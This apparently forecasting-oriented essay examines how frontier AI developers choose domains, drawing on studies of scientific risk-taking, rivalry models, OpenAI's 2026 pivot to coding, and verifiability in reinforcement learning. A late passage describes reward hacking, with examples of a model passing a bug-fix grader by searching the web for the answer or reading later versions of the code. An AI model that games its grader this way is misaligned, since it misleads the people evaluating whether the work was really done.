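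This is what we would expect if job security encouraged people to take more risks. However, the share of novel papers didn't jump at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. The academics were also getting older and better known over those years, and either could have changed how they worked.

About two thirds of the academics started at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one. Nearly all of the academics continued with at least one old topic. So even people who were free to work on almost anything mostly added to what they were doing, much as Gieryn described.

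In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in scientists' own recent papers. Usable ratings came from 5,259 scientists, who judged how novel, feasible and probable each hypothesis was and how willing they would be to pursue it. Rated probability predicted willingness best, with a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they considered those hypotheses less novel.

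The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine. Bao and colleagues think this is because failed experiments are expensive in those fields. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even after accounting for how good they thought the hypotheses were. Senior people may be less open to change, or they may just dislike taking ideas from an AI. Survey respondents also don't have to act on their answers, so the real preference for safe and familiar projects could be stronger or weaker than the survey suggests.

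Bao and colleagues also tested whether AI could predict the scientists' judgements, which is close to what a forecaster wants to do. The general models they prompted to act as judges rated almost every idea as fairly good, and their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. A small model they trained on the scientists' ratings did much better, and agreed with scientists more than reviewers agreed with each other. The general models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may need less of this training. Even so, a forecaster would probably do better by studying what a team has chosen before than by asking a chatbot what the team ought to find interesting.

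The evidence on prestige is less clear. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a finding that competitive funding is associated with more novel projects among high-status scientists but less novel ones among low-status scientists. *Science under Threat?* (2026) reports that after a change in federal policy made some topics politically risky, economists at institutions that depend on federal money used fewer of the targeted terms in work on gender, race and the environment. Prestigious and less prestigious departments did not differ consistently. The threat to their institutions' income changed the topics these economists' papers presented, though some may have only reworded their work.

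### How caution can spread without anyone choosing it

The studies so far attribute caution to what scientists want. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, showed that science could also become cautious through selection, because some kinds of lab produce more successors than others.

O'Connor simulated a community of 100 labs, each with an equal chance of starting out conservative or risk-taking. In every round, each lab attempts a project. Conservative labs succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit when they do. Each risk-taking lab gets its own success rate from the formula

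p = max(0, cx² − f)

where x is a random number between 0 and 1. With c = 0.2 and f = 0.02, about a third of the risk-taking labs never succeed, and the best succeed 18% of the time. When they do succeed, they earn more, from 2 to 20 units depending on the simulation.

The computer then picks d labs at random and closes the oldest. It picks another d labs, and the one with the most credit founds a new lab, because students of successful labs are more likely to get jobs. The new lab is conservative or risk-taking like its parent. O'Connor ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, with 1,000 rounds in each run.

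The simulations favoured risk-taking even when it earned less on average. When a risky success was worth 10 units, risk-taking labs averaged about 0.5 units per round and conservative labs 0.8, yet each type took over equally often. This happened because only the labs at the top reproduce, and the best risk-taking lab averaged 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 units, more than twice as much as a conservative lab. Fiercer competition (a higher d) helped risk-takers further. This goes against the common view that competition for jobs makes science more cautious, although fierce competition could still make individual scientists choose safer projects.

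The result changes if success is hard to pass on. An economist can teach a student to build the next model of household bargaining, but Einstein's students couldn't expect to repeat his success. O'Connor represented this with t, the probability that a new risk-taking lab inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing a new one. When t was low, conservative labs usually took over, because the students of a very successful risk-taker were little more likely to succeed than any other risk-taker.

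O'Connor presents this as a way science could become conservative, without claiming that it did. The model leaves out some pressures, such as a young scientist's need to publish quickly to get a job. It is still useful for thinking about AI companies because it shows that a lot depends on whether people can copy a risky success.

### What carries over to companies

Persistence should carry over to AI developers, since most of its causes exist at companies too. A developer that has worked on coding for two years has RL environments, graders, paying customers and staff who know the domain, and much of that would be worth less in another domain. Without other information, a forecaster should therefore expect a developer to stay in its main domains, and to be more likely to add a domain than to drop one. But Tripodi and colleagues' figures for academics don't apply directly, because the academics'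 topics are much narrower than coding or robotics, and a company with hundreds of researchers can start new topics far more often than a professor can.

Companies can also drop projects faster than academics do, because a chief executive can close a project, whereas nobody can order a tenured professor to stop working on one. Companies probably persist most in domains that bring in revenue or improve their main models, and less in side projects. OpenAI cut several side projects in 2026.

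Funding pressure can also override researchers' habits. The economists in *Science under Threat?* adjusted their work when their institutions' funding was at risk, and a developer that depends on a few investors or large customers may respond to them just as readily.

Developers will probably also expand mostly into adjacent domains. The automated researcher that OpenAI wants to build is a fairly direct extension of its coding agents, and the company's new approach to robotics builds on the general models it was already training.

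Two subjects are adjacent for a physicist if they use the same knowledge, but for an AI developer they are adjacent if the same training method works on both. Mathematics and programming are close in this second sense because a computer can grade both, even though number theorists and web developers share little specialist knowledge.

The penalty for a big move may be smaller for a company than for a scientist, because a company can hire people who already know the new field instead of having to learn it. The PhD applicants did much better with a letter from someone in the new field, and a developer with money can get that kind of connection by recruiting a whole team. But new staff still have to persuade the rest of the company to give them compute.

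Scientists' aversion to risk is the finding least likely to carry over to frontier AI developers. Academics avoid risky projects partly because several failures in a row can damage their careers. Suppose each bold project has an independent 10% chance of success. A scientist who can fit in five before a tenure decision has a 59% chance of ending up with nothing, while a company that runs fifty has about a 0.5% chance. A company can also see how good a failed attempt was and reward the team for it, whereas a university usually judges people by what they publish. James Evans, who worked on both the Foster and Rzhetsky papers, told UChicago Medicine that encouraging more risk would mean rewarding people at the group level, as Bell Labs did, or funding individuals independently of their projects.

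Pooling projects doesn't raise their average reward, though. Foster and colleagues calculated their break-even figure for a scientist who cares only about the average, so a company whose rewards followed the same pattern as citations would also do best by repeating.

The rewards for AI companies are probably different from those for scientists. In the citation data, a successful jump received about 1.5 times as many citations as a repeat. If a new capability earned a company ten times as much as a routine improvement, it would only have to succeed a tenth as often to be worth trying. OpenAI's automated researcher looks like this kind of risky project, since it may not work but would be enormously valuable if it did.

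O'Connor's model also suggests that companies should take more risks than academic labs. When a risky training method works, the company has it in code, and other teams can use it the next day, so t is roughly close to 1. Frontier developers have probably also been through a selection process like O'Connor's. They are at the frontier because some early gambles paid off, and we hear much less about the companies whose gambles didn't. Studying only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to learn how much risk AI companies take is therefore somewhat like studying only prize winners to learn how much risk scientists take.

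Researchers at AI companies may also differ from professors in their willingness to take risks. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, surveyed 4,357 US professors and found that those who did more applied work, aimed at businesses and policymakers, were more willing to take risks in their personal lives. If the same is true of researchers who leave universities for AI companies, these companies employ people less cautious than the average professor. But the survey covered only professors, and only 3.3% of those invited completed it.

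Companies also have reasons to be cautious. A company can spread its risk across fifty small experiments but not across fifty frontier training runs, and one bad idea in a frontier run can waste a huge amount of compute. Bao and colleagues found the most caution in fields where failure is expensive, so developers may be most cautious about their core runs. Customers also mostly ask for better versions of what they already use. Anthropic attributes most AI progress to incremental work, which sounds a lot like repeating.

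My best guess is that leaders of frontier AI developers choose domains more boldly than academics do, but that the daily work within each domain is about as incremental as science usually is.

 

Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. Foster and colleagues couldn't see failed projects, and outsiders see even less of what happens inside a developer, where a team can work on a new domain for a year and disband without any public announcement. Forecasters who estimate q by counting past launches will underestimate it, because the count leaves out abandoned attempts.

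## What a problem is worth to a developer, and how rivals change the answer

A forecaster who wants to improve on a count of past launches has to work out what each domain is worth to the developer and whether rivals there make it more or less attractive.

Work in a domain can bring revenue, prestige or better recruits, or speed up the developer's own research. Outsiders can estimate all of these benefits, some much more precisely than others.

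### What a domain brings in

Revenue became easier to estimate in October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that first-half revenue rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026. Profits and losses are a poorer guide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was non-cash accounting charges.

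The filing also hints at which domains bring in money. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month on average, or under $900 a year. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME cover story summarised in Chinese in 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), puts Anthropic's revenue in August at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, against about $40 billion for OpenAI. It would take over 70 million non-coding users to bring in $65 billion, so most of the money must come from coding and from businesses that build Claude into their own products, some of which are coding tools.

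A forecaster should also subtract what a domain costs, especially in compute. A video app and a coding tool with a million users each may look equally successful from outside, but the video app probably earns much less per chip it uses.

Prestige is harder to measure, because its benefits come indirectly, through investors, customers and the press. One sign of its value is how strongly rivals react. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in December 2025 when a new version of Google's Gemini topped the leaderboards. Prestige can also fade quickly. OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, downloads had fallen 45% by January.

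Good researchers can choose their employer, so a company may keep working in a domain partly to attract and retain them. Outsiders can look for evidence of this in who leaves when a company drops a domain. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 senior departures from OpenAI between April and July 2026, after the company had cut back several projects. Those who left included the heads of Sora and of OpenAI's science programme. This is fairly weak evidence, since people also left teams that OpenAI wasn't cutting, and Fidji Simo, the executive who had led the cuts, left for health reasons.

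The value of a skill to a company's own research depends on how much of that research uses it. Epoch AI's list of tasks in AI research is a good checklist for this. Coding helps with a large share of the tasks, while loading a dishwasher helps with none. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code, which gives a sense of how much coding already matters at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

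Coding does well on every count, which largely explains why developers pushed on it early. Robotics has done well mainly on prestige. Leaders can still overrule these considerations. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the vote after the share sale, so a domain they care about can get compute even if shareholders would prefer something else.

### Dividing the work between rivals

A domain's value to a developer also depends on who else is working on it. Philosophers of science have studied a similar question about scientists since at least 1990, when Philip Kitcher published a model of how scientists divide up their work. Michael Strevens developed the idea in 2003.

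Suppose chemists could make a new cancer drug in two ways. The first will probably work if a reasonable number of people try it. The second is unlikely to work, but a few people are enough to give it its full chance of success. If every chemist picks the approach most likely to succeed, nobody tries the second, and there is no backup if the first fails.

Kitcher and Strevens argued that self-interest can solve this problem. Someone who joins a hundred others on the most promising approach has little chance of getting the credit, so a few ambitious people will try one that is less likely to succeed. Strevens thought that the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery earns prestige and the runners-up get little or nothing, pushes scientists close to the best division of labour. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that his defence of the rule only works if findings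 can generally be replicated.

The argument also assumes that scientists know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested this in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* by simulating 500 scientists who had to choose between two equally valuable projects, an easy one and a harder one that needed more people. The scientists were scattered over a map, and each could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance.

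When every scientist could see all the others, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results. When they could see only about half as far, most chose the easy project, and when they could see less than about 30% as far, nobody chose the harder one. A scientist who sees few colleagues behaves as if the whole community were small, and in a small community it makes sense for everyone to choose the easy project.

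AI developers can see each other's products but much less of each other's unreleased projects. Some crowding may therefore be accidental, because several companies each believe they are early to the same problem.

### Two developers and two problems

*Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) describes and extends a simpler model by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren. In the model, each team picks one problem and succeeds or fails independently of the others. Teams that solve the same problem share its value equally.

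If k teams work on a problem worth w, and each has a chance f of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The teams are identical, so each can expect an equal share of the average payout:

w(1 − (1 − f)^k) / k

Suppose two developers can each choose problem A, worth 10, or problem B, worth 6, and each has an independent 0.5 chance of solving the problem it chooses. If both choose A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75, and each expects half the resulting value, 10 × 0.75 / 2 = 3.75. A developer that moves to B alone expects 6 × 0.5 = 3, so both stay on A.

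The two developers would produce more in total if they worked on different problems. One developer on each problem produces 5 + 3 = 8 on average, while two on A produce 7.5. But neither wants to move to B, because the one that moves would get 3 while the one left on A would get 5.

A small change can alter the outcome. If the chance of success on B rises to 0.7, a developer that moves there expects 4.2 rather than 3.75, so one of them moves. The same happens if B's value rises above 7.5.

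The result also depends on what happens when both developers succeed. The table compares the original example with other cases. In each, A is worth 10 and one developer's chance of success on A is 0.5.

| Case | Expected reward each if both choose A | Expected reward for moving to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.75 | 3.00 | Both choose A |
| Chance of success on B is 0.7 | 3.75 | 4.20 | They split |
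| B is worth 8 | 3.75 | 4.00 | They split |
| If both succeed, each still gets 90% of A's value | 4.75 | 3.00 | Both choose A |
| If both succeed, a price war leaves each with 10% of A's value | 2.75 | 3.00 | They split |
| On A, both succeed or both fail | 2.50 | 3.00 | They split |

The most useful thing to find out about a crowded domain is how much a second successful developer would earn. In the original example, developers crowd onto A as long as each keeps more than 20% of A's value when both succeed.

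Crowding does the most harm on problems that developers expect to solve. If each developer has the same chance f of solving either problem, both choose A whenever B is worth less than A's value times (1 − f/2). But they would produce more in total by splitting up whenever B is worth more than A's value times (1 − f). If A is worth 10 and f is 0.5, crowding is therefore wasteful when B is worth between 5 and 7.5. With f at 0.9, the range widens to between 1 and 5.5. With f at 0.1, it narrows to between 9 and 9.5, because a second team adds almost as much as the first when each is unlikely to succeed.

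Kleinberg and Oren proved that selfish choices always produce at least half of the best possible total, so the waste is limited. In the example, selfish choices produce 94%. But Carmon and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears if each successful team gets the full value however many others succeed. Every team then picks the most attractive problem, even if a hundred others are nearly as good.

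If a third developer is added to the original example when two are already on A, it would expect 2.92 from joining them and 3 from taking B, so it takes B. This matters for estimating q, the chance that at least one frontier developer pursues a domain. A domain that is no developer's first choice becomes more likely to be pursued as the number of well-funded developers grows, provided that rivals' success reduces the reward for joining them.

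### Hot areas and quick wins

Economists have reached similar conclusions about companies. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) modelled an economy of researchers choosing among problems. They found that too many go to "hot" areas, where each researcher's expected return is highest. An area can be hot because its problems are valuable or only because they are easy. An extra researcher in a hot area mostly takes returns from the others there, and has no reason to take their loss into account.

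Hopenhayn and Squintani think the loss from competition is larger when researchers move on to new problems over time. In one of their examples, two researchers choose between a problem worth 3 and a problem worth 1. One researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. With only one attempt, putting both on the big problem is as good as splitting them up. With two attempts, splitting them up at first is slightly better (an expected total of about 2.55 against 2.50), because both can work on the big problem next if it's still unsolved. Competing researchers would still both start on the big problem.

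Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found two opposing biases. Companies race for discoveries that are easy but less valuable, and they also take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the benefit. Both biases seem to apply to frontier developers. An automated AI researcher is extremely difficult to build, but a developer that succeeded could use it privately and keep much of the benefit.

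More rivals should strengthen the bias towards quick wins. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6, where inventing one halves the value of the other. Inventing the vaccine first yields a total value of 10 + 3 = 13, while inventing the treatment first yields 6 + 5 = 11. But if the treatment is quicker to invent, companies are tempted to pursue it first. With more companies, each expects a smaller share of whatever comes later, so each cares more about making the first invention.

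Bryan and colleagues then used data on drug companies in the first half of 2020 to estimate how much Covid-19 research was misdirected. In the best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. But when they assumed that firms could collect the full social value of their inventions, only a small part of that gap remained. Racing distorted the firms' choices, but the bigger problem was that vaccines are worth far more to society than to the companies that make them. The same could be true of AI. If so, a forecaster would learn more from asking who pays for a capability than from counting rivals.

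Competition also affects how well people do the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins along with objective measures of their accuracy. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would earn, and treated this prediction as a measure of the structure's potential. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

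The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be part of a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups that were meant to cover many proteins and cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as a protein's potential rose, which suggests that the race to publish led scientists to do lower-quality work. Later teams usually improved on the rushed work, at an estimated cost of billions of dollars. A forecaster should probably expect something similar in contested AI domains, with capabilities arriving early in rough form and becoming reliable later.

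Scientists overestimate the penalty for losing a race. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in the same database and found that the losing paper still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The biologists they surveyed expected losing papers to get 59% fewer citations than winning ones, but the real penalty was 21%. The biologists also estimated a 27% chance of being beaten between submission and publication, when the real figure was about 3%. If executives are as pessimistic as biologists, they will race harder than the real rewards justify, so their beliefs about coming second matter as well as the actual penalty.

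### What changes for AI companies

Several assumptions in these models don't fit frontier developers, and the errors push in different directions.

Developers can work on several problems at once, as Google can with coding, video and robots, so the question is how they divide their compute. They can each do a little work in many domains and still crowd heavily into one.

Rivals don't split the value equally either. Customers can pay for two coding assistants, and a market can grow when a second good product arrives. The gain to a developer's own research isn't divided, since Anthropic's engineers don't become less productive when OpenAI's get a better coding model. Developers therefore crowd into the same problems more than the equal-split model predicts, especially in domains that help with AI research. But a price war could leave the second developer with very little.

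Developers tend to succeed at the same things around the same time, because they hire each other's staff, read some of the same papers and use similar training methods. As the last row of the table shows, this should encourage them to work on different problems, since a developer that succeeds at a problem its rivals are also pursuing will usually have to share the reward.

Developers also don't know the values and chances in advance. A rival's success reduces what a newcomer can win, but it can still attract followers because it is often the best evidence available that customers want something and that current methods can deliver it. In the example, suppose another company has already succeeded on A, so that a newcomer could win at most half of A's value, or 5. If the newcomer still thinks its chance on A is 0.5, it expects 2.5 and should choose B, which offers 3. But if it concludes from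 the rival's success that its chance is above 0.6, it should choose A.

### OpenAI drops its side quests

OpenAI's change of direction in March 2026 is a good test of these models, because its leaders said which rival had prompted it. In 2025 the company had announced a series of new products, including Sora, a web browser called Atlas, shopping features for ChatGPT and a hardware device. Altman compared this to backing several startups inside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that current and former employees described a lack of focus and said compute often moved between teams at short notice.

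In March, Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told staff that the company would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. She called Anthropic's success in those areas a "wake-up call" and warned staff not to get distracted by side quests. Anthropic had pursued far fewer projects, and its Claude Code had become the leading coding tool.

OpenAI shut Sora down the following week, and Disney's deal to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters collapsed. The Decoder had just reported a plan to move video generation into ChatGPT, but Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that the company then ruled that out too. Even a well-sourced report of a company's plans can go out of date within days.

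An equal-split model with fixed chances of success would have predicted the opposite. Anthropic's lead in coding should have made coding less attractive to OpenAI, and its absence from video should have made video more attractive. OpenAI instead acted like a company learning from a rival's success. Anthropic had shown that businesses would pay a great deal for coding agents, and OpenAI already had strong coding models, so its chance of success must have looked high. OpenAI also wanted better coding agents for its own research.

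But the closure of Sora probably had other causes too. Axios notes that the app used a lot of compute, lost money, and had drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright, and that OpenAI was preparing to go public. Sora's downloads were already falling. OpenAI might well have closed it without any pressure from Anthropic, so rivalry better explains where the company moved its resources than what it cut.

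The case also suggests that dropping products and deals is much better evidence of a change in priorities than an announcement is. After the "code red" of December 2025, OpenAI was supposed to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT, yet Tech Brew found that new projects kept coming at about the same pace. The following March, the company closed a famous product and gave up a billion-dollar deal.

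Even then, OpenAI only partly narrowed its work. It kept its hardware device and, in March, still planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Sora's research team went on to simulate the physical world for robotics. By August, according to 爱范儿's summary of the TIME article, the company's ambitions still included chips, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. Altman admitted in the same article that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and pretraining research. The company had moved compute and staff to its coding agent, Codex, which was replacing ChatGPT as its main product.

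The change seems to have worked, at least in attracting users. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and that Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million by October. Because the October figure includes another product, comparing the two greatly overstates Codex's own growth.

The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI later planned to bring Sora back, after its rivals xAI and Google had continued working on video. The crowding models predict roughly this, since one domain becomes more attractive again when another, like coding, becomes crowded. The plan could also just mean that OpenAI had more compute to spare. Either way, a forecaster who had treated Sora's closure as the permanent end of OpenAI's video work would have been too confident.

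### Where developers still differ

Rivals don't always copy each other, so a forecaster can't assume that a prediction about one developer applies to the rest. Anthropic had deliberately stayed out of audio, image and video generation while Google and xAI built video models. The gap in vision between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also suggests that developers make different choices.

Much of this follows from differences in value and in chance of success. Google owns YouTube and a large advertising business, so a good video model is worth more to Google than to Anthropic. A company with a strong coding team has a higher f in coding than one that would have to hire a new team. Models that assume identical developers leave out these differences and probably overstate how common crowding is. It is best to estimate w and f for each developer separately before asking how rivals would change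 the answer.

There is some evidence that AI research as a whole has become narrower. *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, a 2020 preprint by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, analysed the topics of AI papers posted online. It found that topic diversity had stopped growing in recent years, and that papers involving private companies were less diverse than academic ones but more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, the social effects of AI and applications such as health.

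The study is old for this field, and it covers only published papers, which may be a poor guide to what secretive frontier developers do. Paper topics are also closer to methods than to domains, and companies can apply nearly the same methods to different domains, as Anthropic and Google do with reinforcement learning.

Narrow methods still matter for forecasting. If every developer relies on large models and RL, they will tend to find the same domains easy and the same domains hard. A domain where those methods fail could then get no serious effort from any developer, however many there are. A forecaster who treated each company as an independent chance would overestimate q for that domain.

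## Whether a problem can be checked, trained on and measured

RL requires a way to score the model's attempts, so developers that rely on it tend to favour problems whose answers a computer can grade.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a grader

An RL task consists of a prompt and a grader. For a bug fix, the grader can be the project's own tests. For a written report, it might be another language model that grades the report against a rubric.

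In one common kind of RL, the model attempts the same task many times, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the average. The signal from attempt i is roughly

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug 64 times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is about 0.03, so each success gets a signal of 0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing.

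Tasks therefore have to be hard but possible. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier developers, smaller labs and RL environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% chance on each attempt has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64) and a 92% chance in 128. If its chance is only 0.1%, it will probably fail all 64 and learn nothing from them.

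### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task good for training:

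1. People agree on what a good solution is. They agree about sudokus but often not about poems.
2. A grader can check a solution within seconds.
3. A grader can check many solutions at once. A company can run a test suite on thousands of computers, but it can't hire enough lawyers to mark a million contracts a day.
4. The score closely tracks the quality of the solution. Last month's return is a poor score for an investment strategy, because luck affects it so much.
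5. The score can rank several solutions to the same problem. Most benchmarks only mark an answer right or wrong, though Wei notes that averaging over many questions gives a smoother score.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve can search for this hexagon by proposing and testing many candidate solutions. A computer can quickly check whether the eleven fit, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

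Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI will learn to do. Karpathy adds that the environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again. The need to reset matters a lot outside software, because nobody can return a company to its state before a bad merger, while a programmer can restore an earlier version of a codebase in seconds.

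Wei's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning about training. He says that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed any of the first four conditions. So few popular benchmarks are hard to check, and we can't tell from the record how AI would have done on more benchmarks of that kind.

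### Scoring three domains

The table shows how three domains score on each of Wei's conditions, where 0 means the condition is not met, 1 partly met and 2 met. The scores are rough judgements. Formal proof means writing a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

| Condition | Formal proof | Spreadsheet work | Long-term business advice |
|---|---|---|---|
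| People agree on what is good | 2 | 1 (the figures have right answers, but layout is a matter of taste) | 1 (everyone likes profit, but advisers disagree about strategy) |
| Checking takes seconds | 2 (longer for very long proofs) | 2 | 0 (results take years) |
| A grader can check many answers at once | 2 | 2 | 0 (each test needs a real company) |
| The score tracks quality | 2 (if the formal statement is the right one) | 1 (a file with correct figures can still be a mess) | 0 (luck and the economy matter more) |
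| The grader can rank answers | 1 (a proof passes or fails, but a grader can count finished steps) | 2 (it can count correct cells) | 1 (profits are easy to rank, but companies differ) |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 2 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because one very low score can matter more than several good ones. If every answer takes five years to check, a grader that can rank the answers perfectly hardly helps. A domain's lowest score is therefore worth considering along with its total. Business advice gets three zeros, all because checking it means waiting for results from real companies.

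The checklist mostly helps estimate s, the chance of success, and to a lesser extent q, the chance that anyone tries. But it leaves out a domain's value, and spending on RL environments suggests that value matters a great deal.

### What developers pay for

According to Barber and Denain, the current wave of RL started with OpenAI's o1, which the company trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Maths was convenient because most maths tasks need only a question and an answer, with no simulated software.

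By the time of the interviews, demand was growing fastest for office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building pivot tables. One founder expected this area to "explode" because labs care about what is valuable and what they can measure. Another interviewee said that "math might be shrinking", and a founder said that maths tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. Formal proof meets the checklist better than spreadsheet work does, but the new money was going to spreadsheet work. Once a domain is checkable enough, how much a developer spends on it probably depends mainly on its value.

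Building a grader for office software is cheap by frontier AI standards. Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training.

Suppose a developer buys a copy of an accounting program for $300,000 and 500 tasks at $1,000 each. With $1.2 million of compute, the total cost is $2 million. Exclusive rights would multiply the purchase price by four or five and raise the total to about $5 million. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was around $19 billion. A developer could therefore train on dozens of office programs without choosing between them, and no single purchase would be large enough to count as a push.

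Total spending on RL environments can still be large. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which relays reporting by Forbes, estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for RL environments.

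Investors expect more growth. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷* reports that AfterQuery, which sells training data to AI developers, was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion in September. Bespoke Labs, which sells agent environments as well as data, had raised $40 million by July. Valuations reflect investors' hopes, so AfterQuery's tenfold rise doesn't mean that developers' spending rose tenfold.

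Developers were still working on both office software and mathematics in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI published a large set of new theorems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and a separate piece about using Ironclad, a contract management product, to improve its models' computer use.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, even though models' behavior has improved over the past year. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug might search the web for the solution, or look at later versions of the project that already contain the fix. Builders have to test a grader against this many times before they can rely on it.

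Reward hacking makes it harder to meet the fourth condition, that the score tracks quality. A spreadsheet grader that works for today's model may fail when a stronger model finds a loophole, so a domain's rating on the checklist can fall as models improve. Scores can also miss differences in quality when the model doesn't cheat. One researcher noted that many pieces of code pass the tests, but some have a much better design, which the tests don't measure.

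### When a benchmark becomes a target

A benchmark question, like a training task, has a prompt and a grader, so developers can train on similar tasks as soon as a benchmark becomes popular. Barber and Denain found that some environments on the market are based on prominent benchmarks. A company can also cite a higher score in its next launch announcement.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, machine learning researchers working on a given task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. A few elite institutions had created many of the most used ones. Sharing a dataset makes results easy to compare, but it also lets whoever builds a popular dataset influence what other researchers work on.

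A developer can also influence the test, as with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The best models solved under 2% of them. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became public only when OpenAI announced a record score.

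OpenAI then commissioned harder problems. Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them, each turning a few weeks of research into one question that a computer could mark. The model submits a short program that returns its answer. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
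| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

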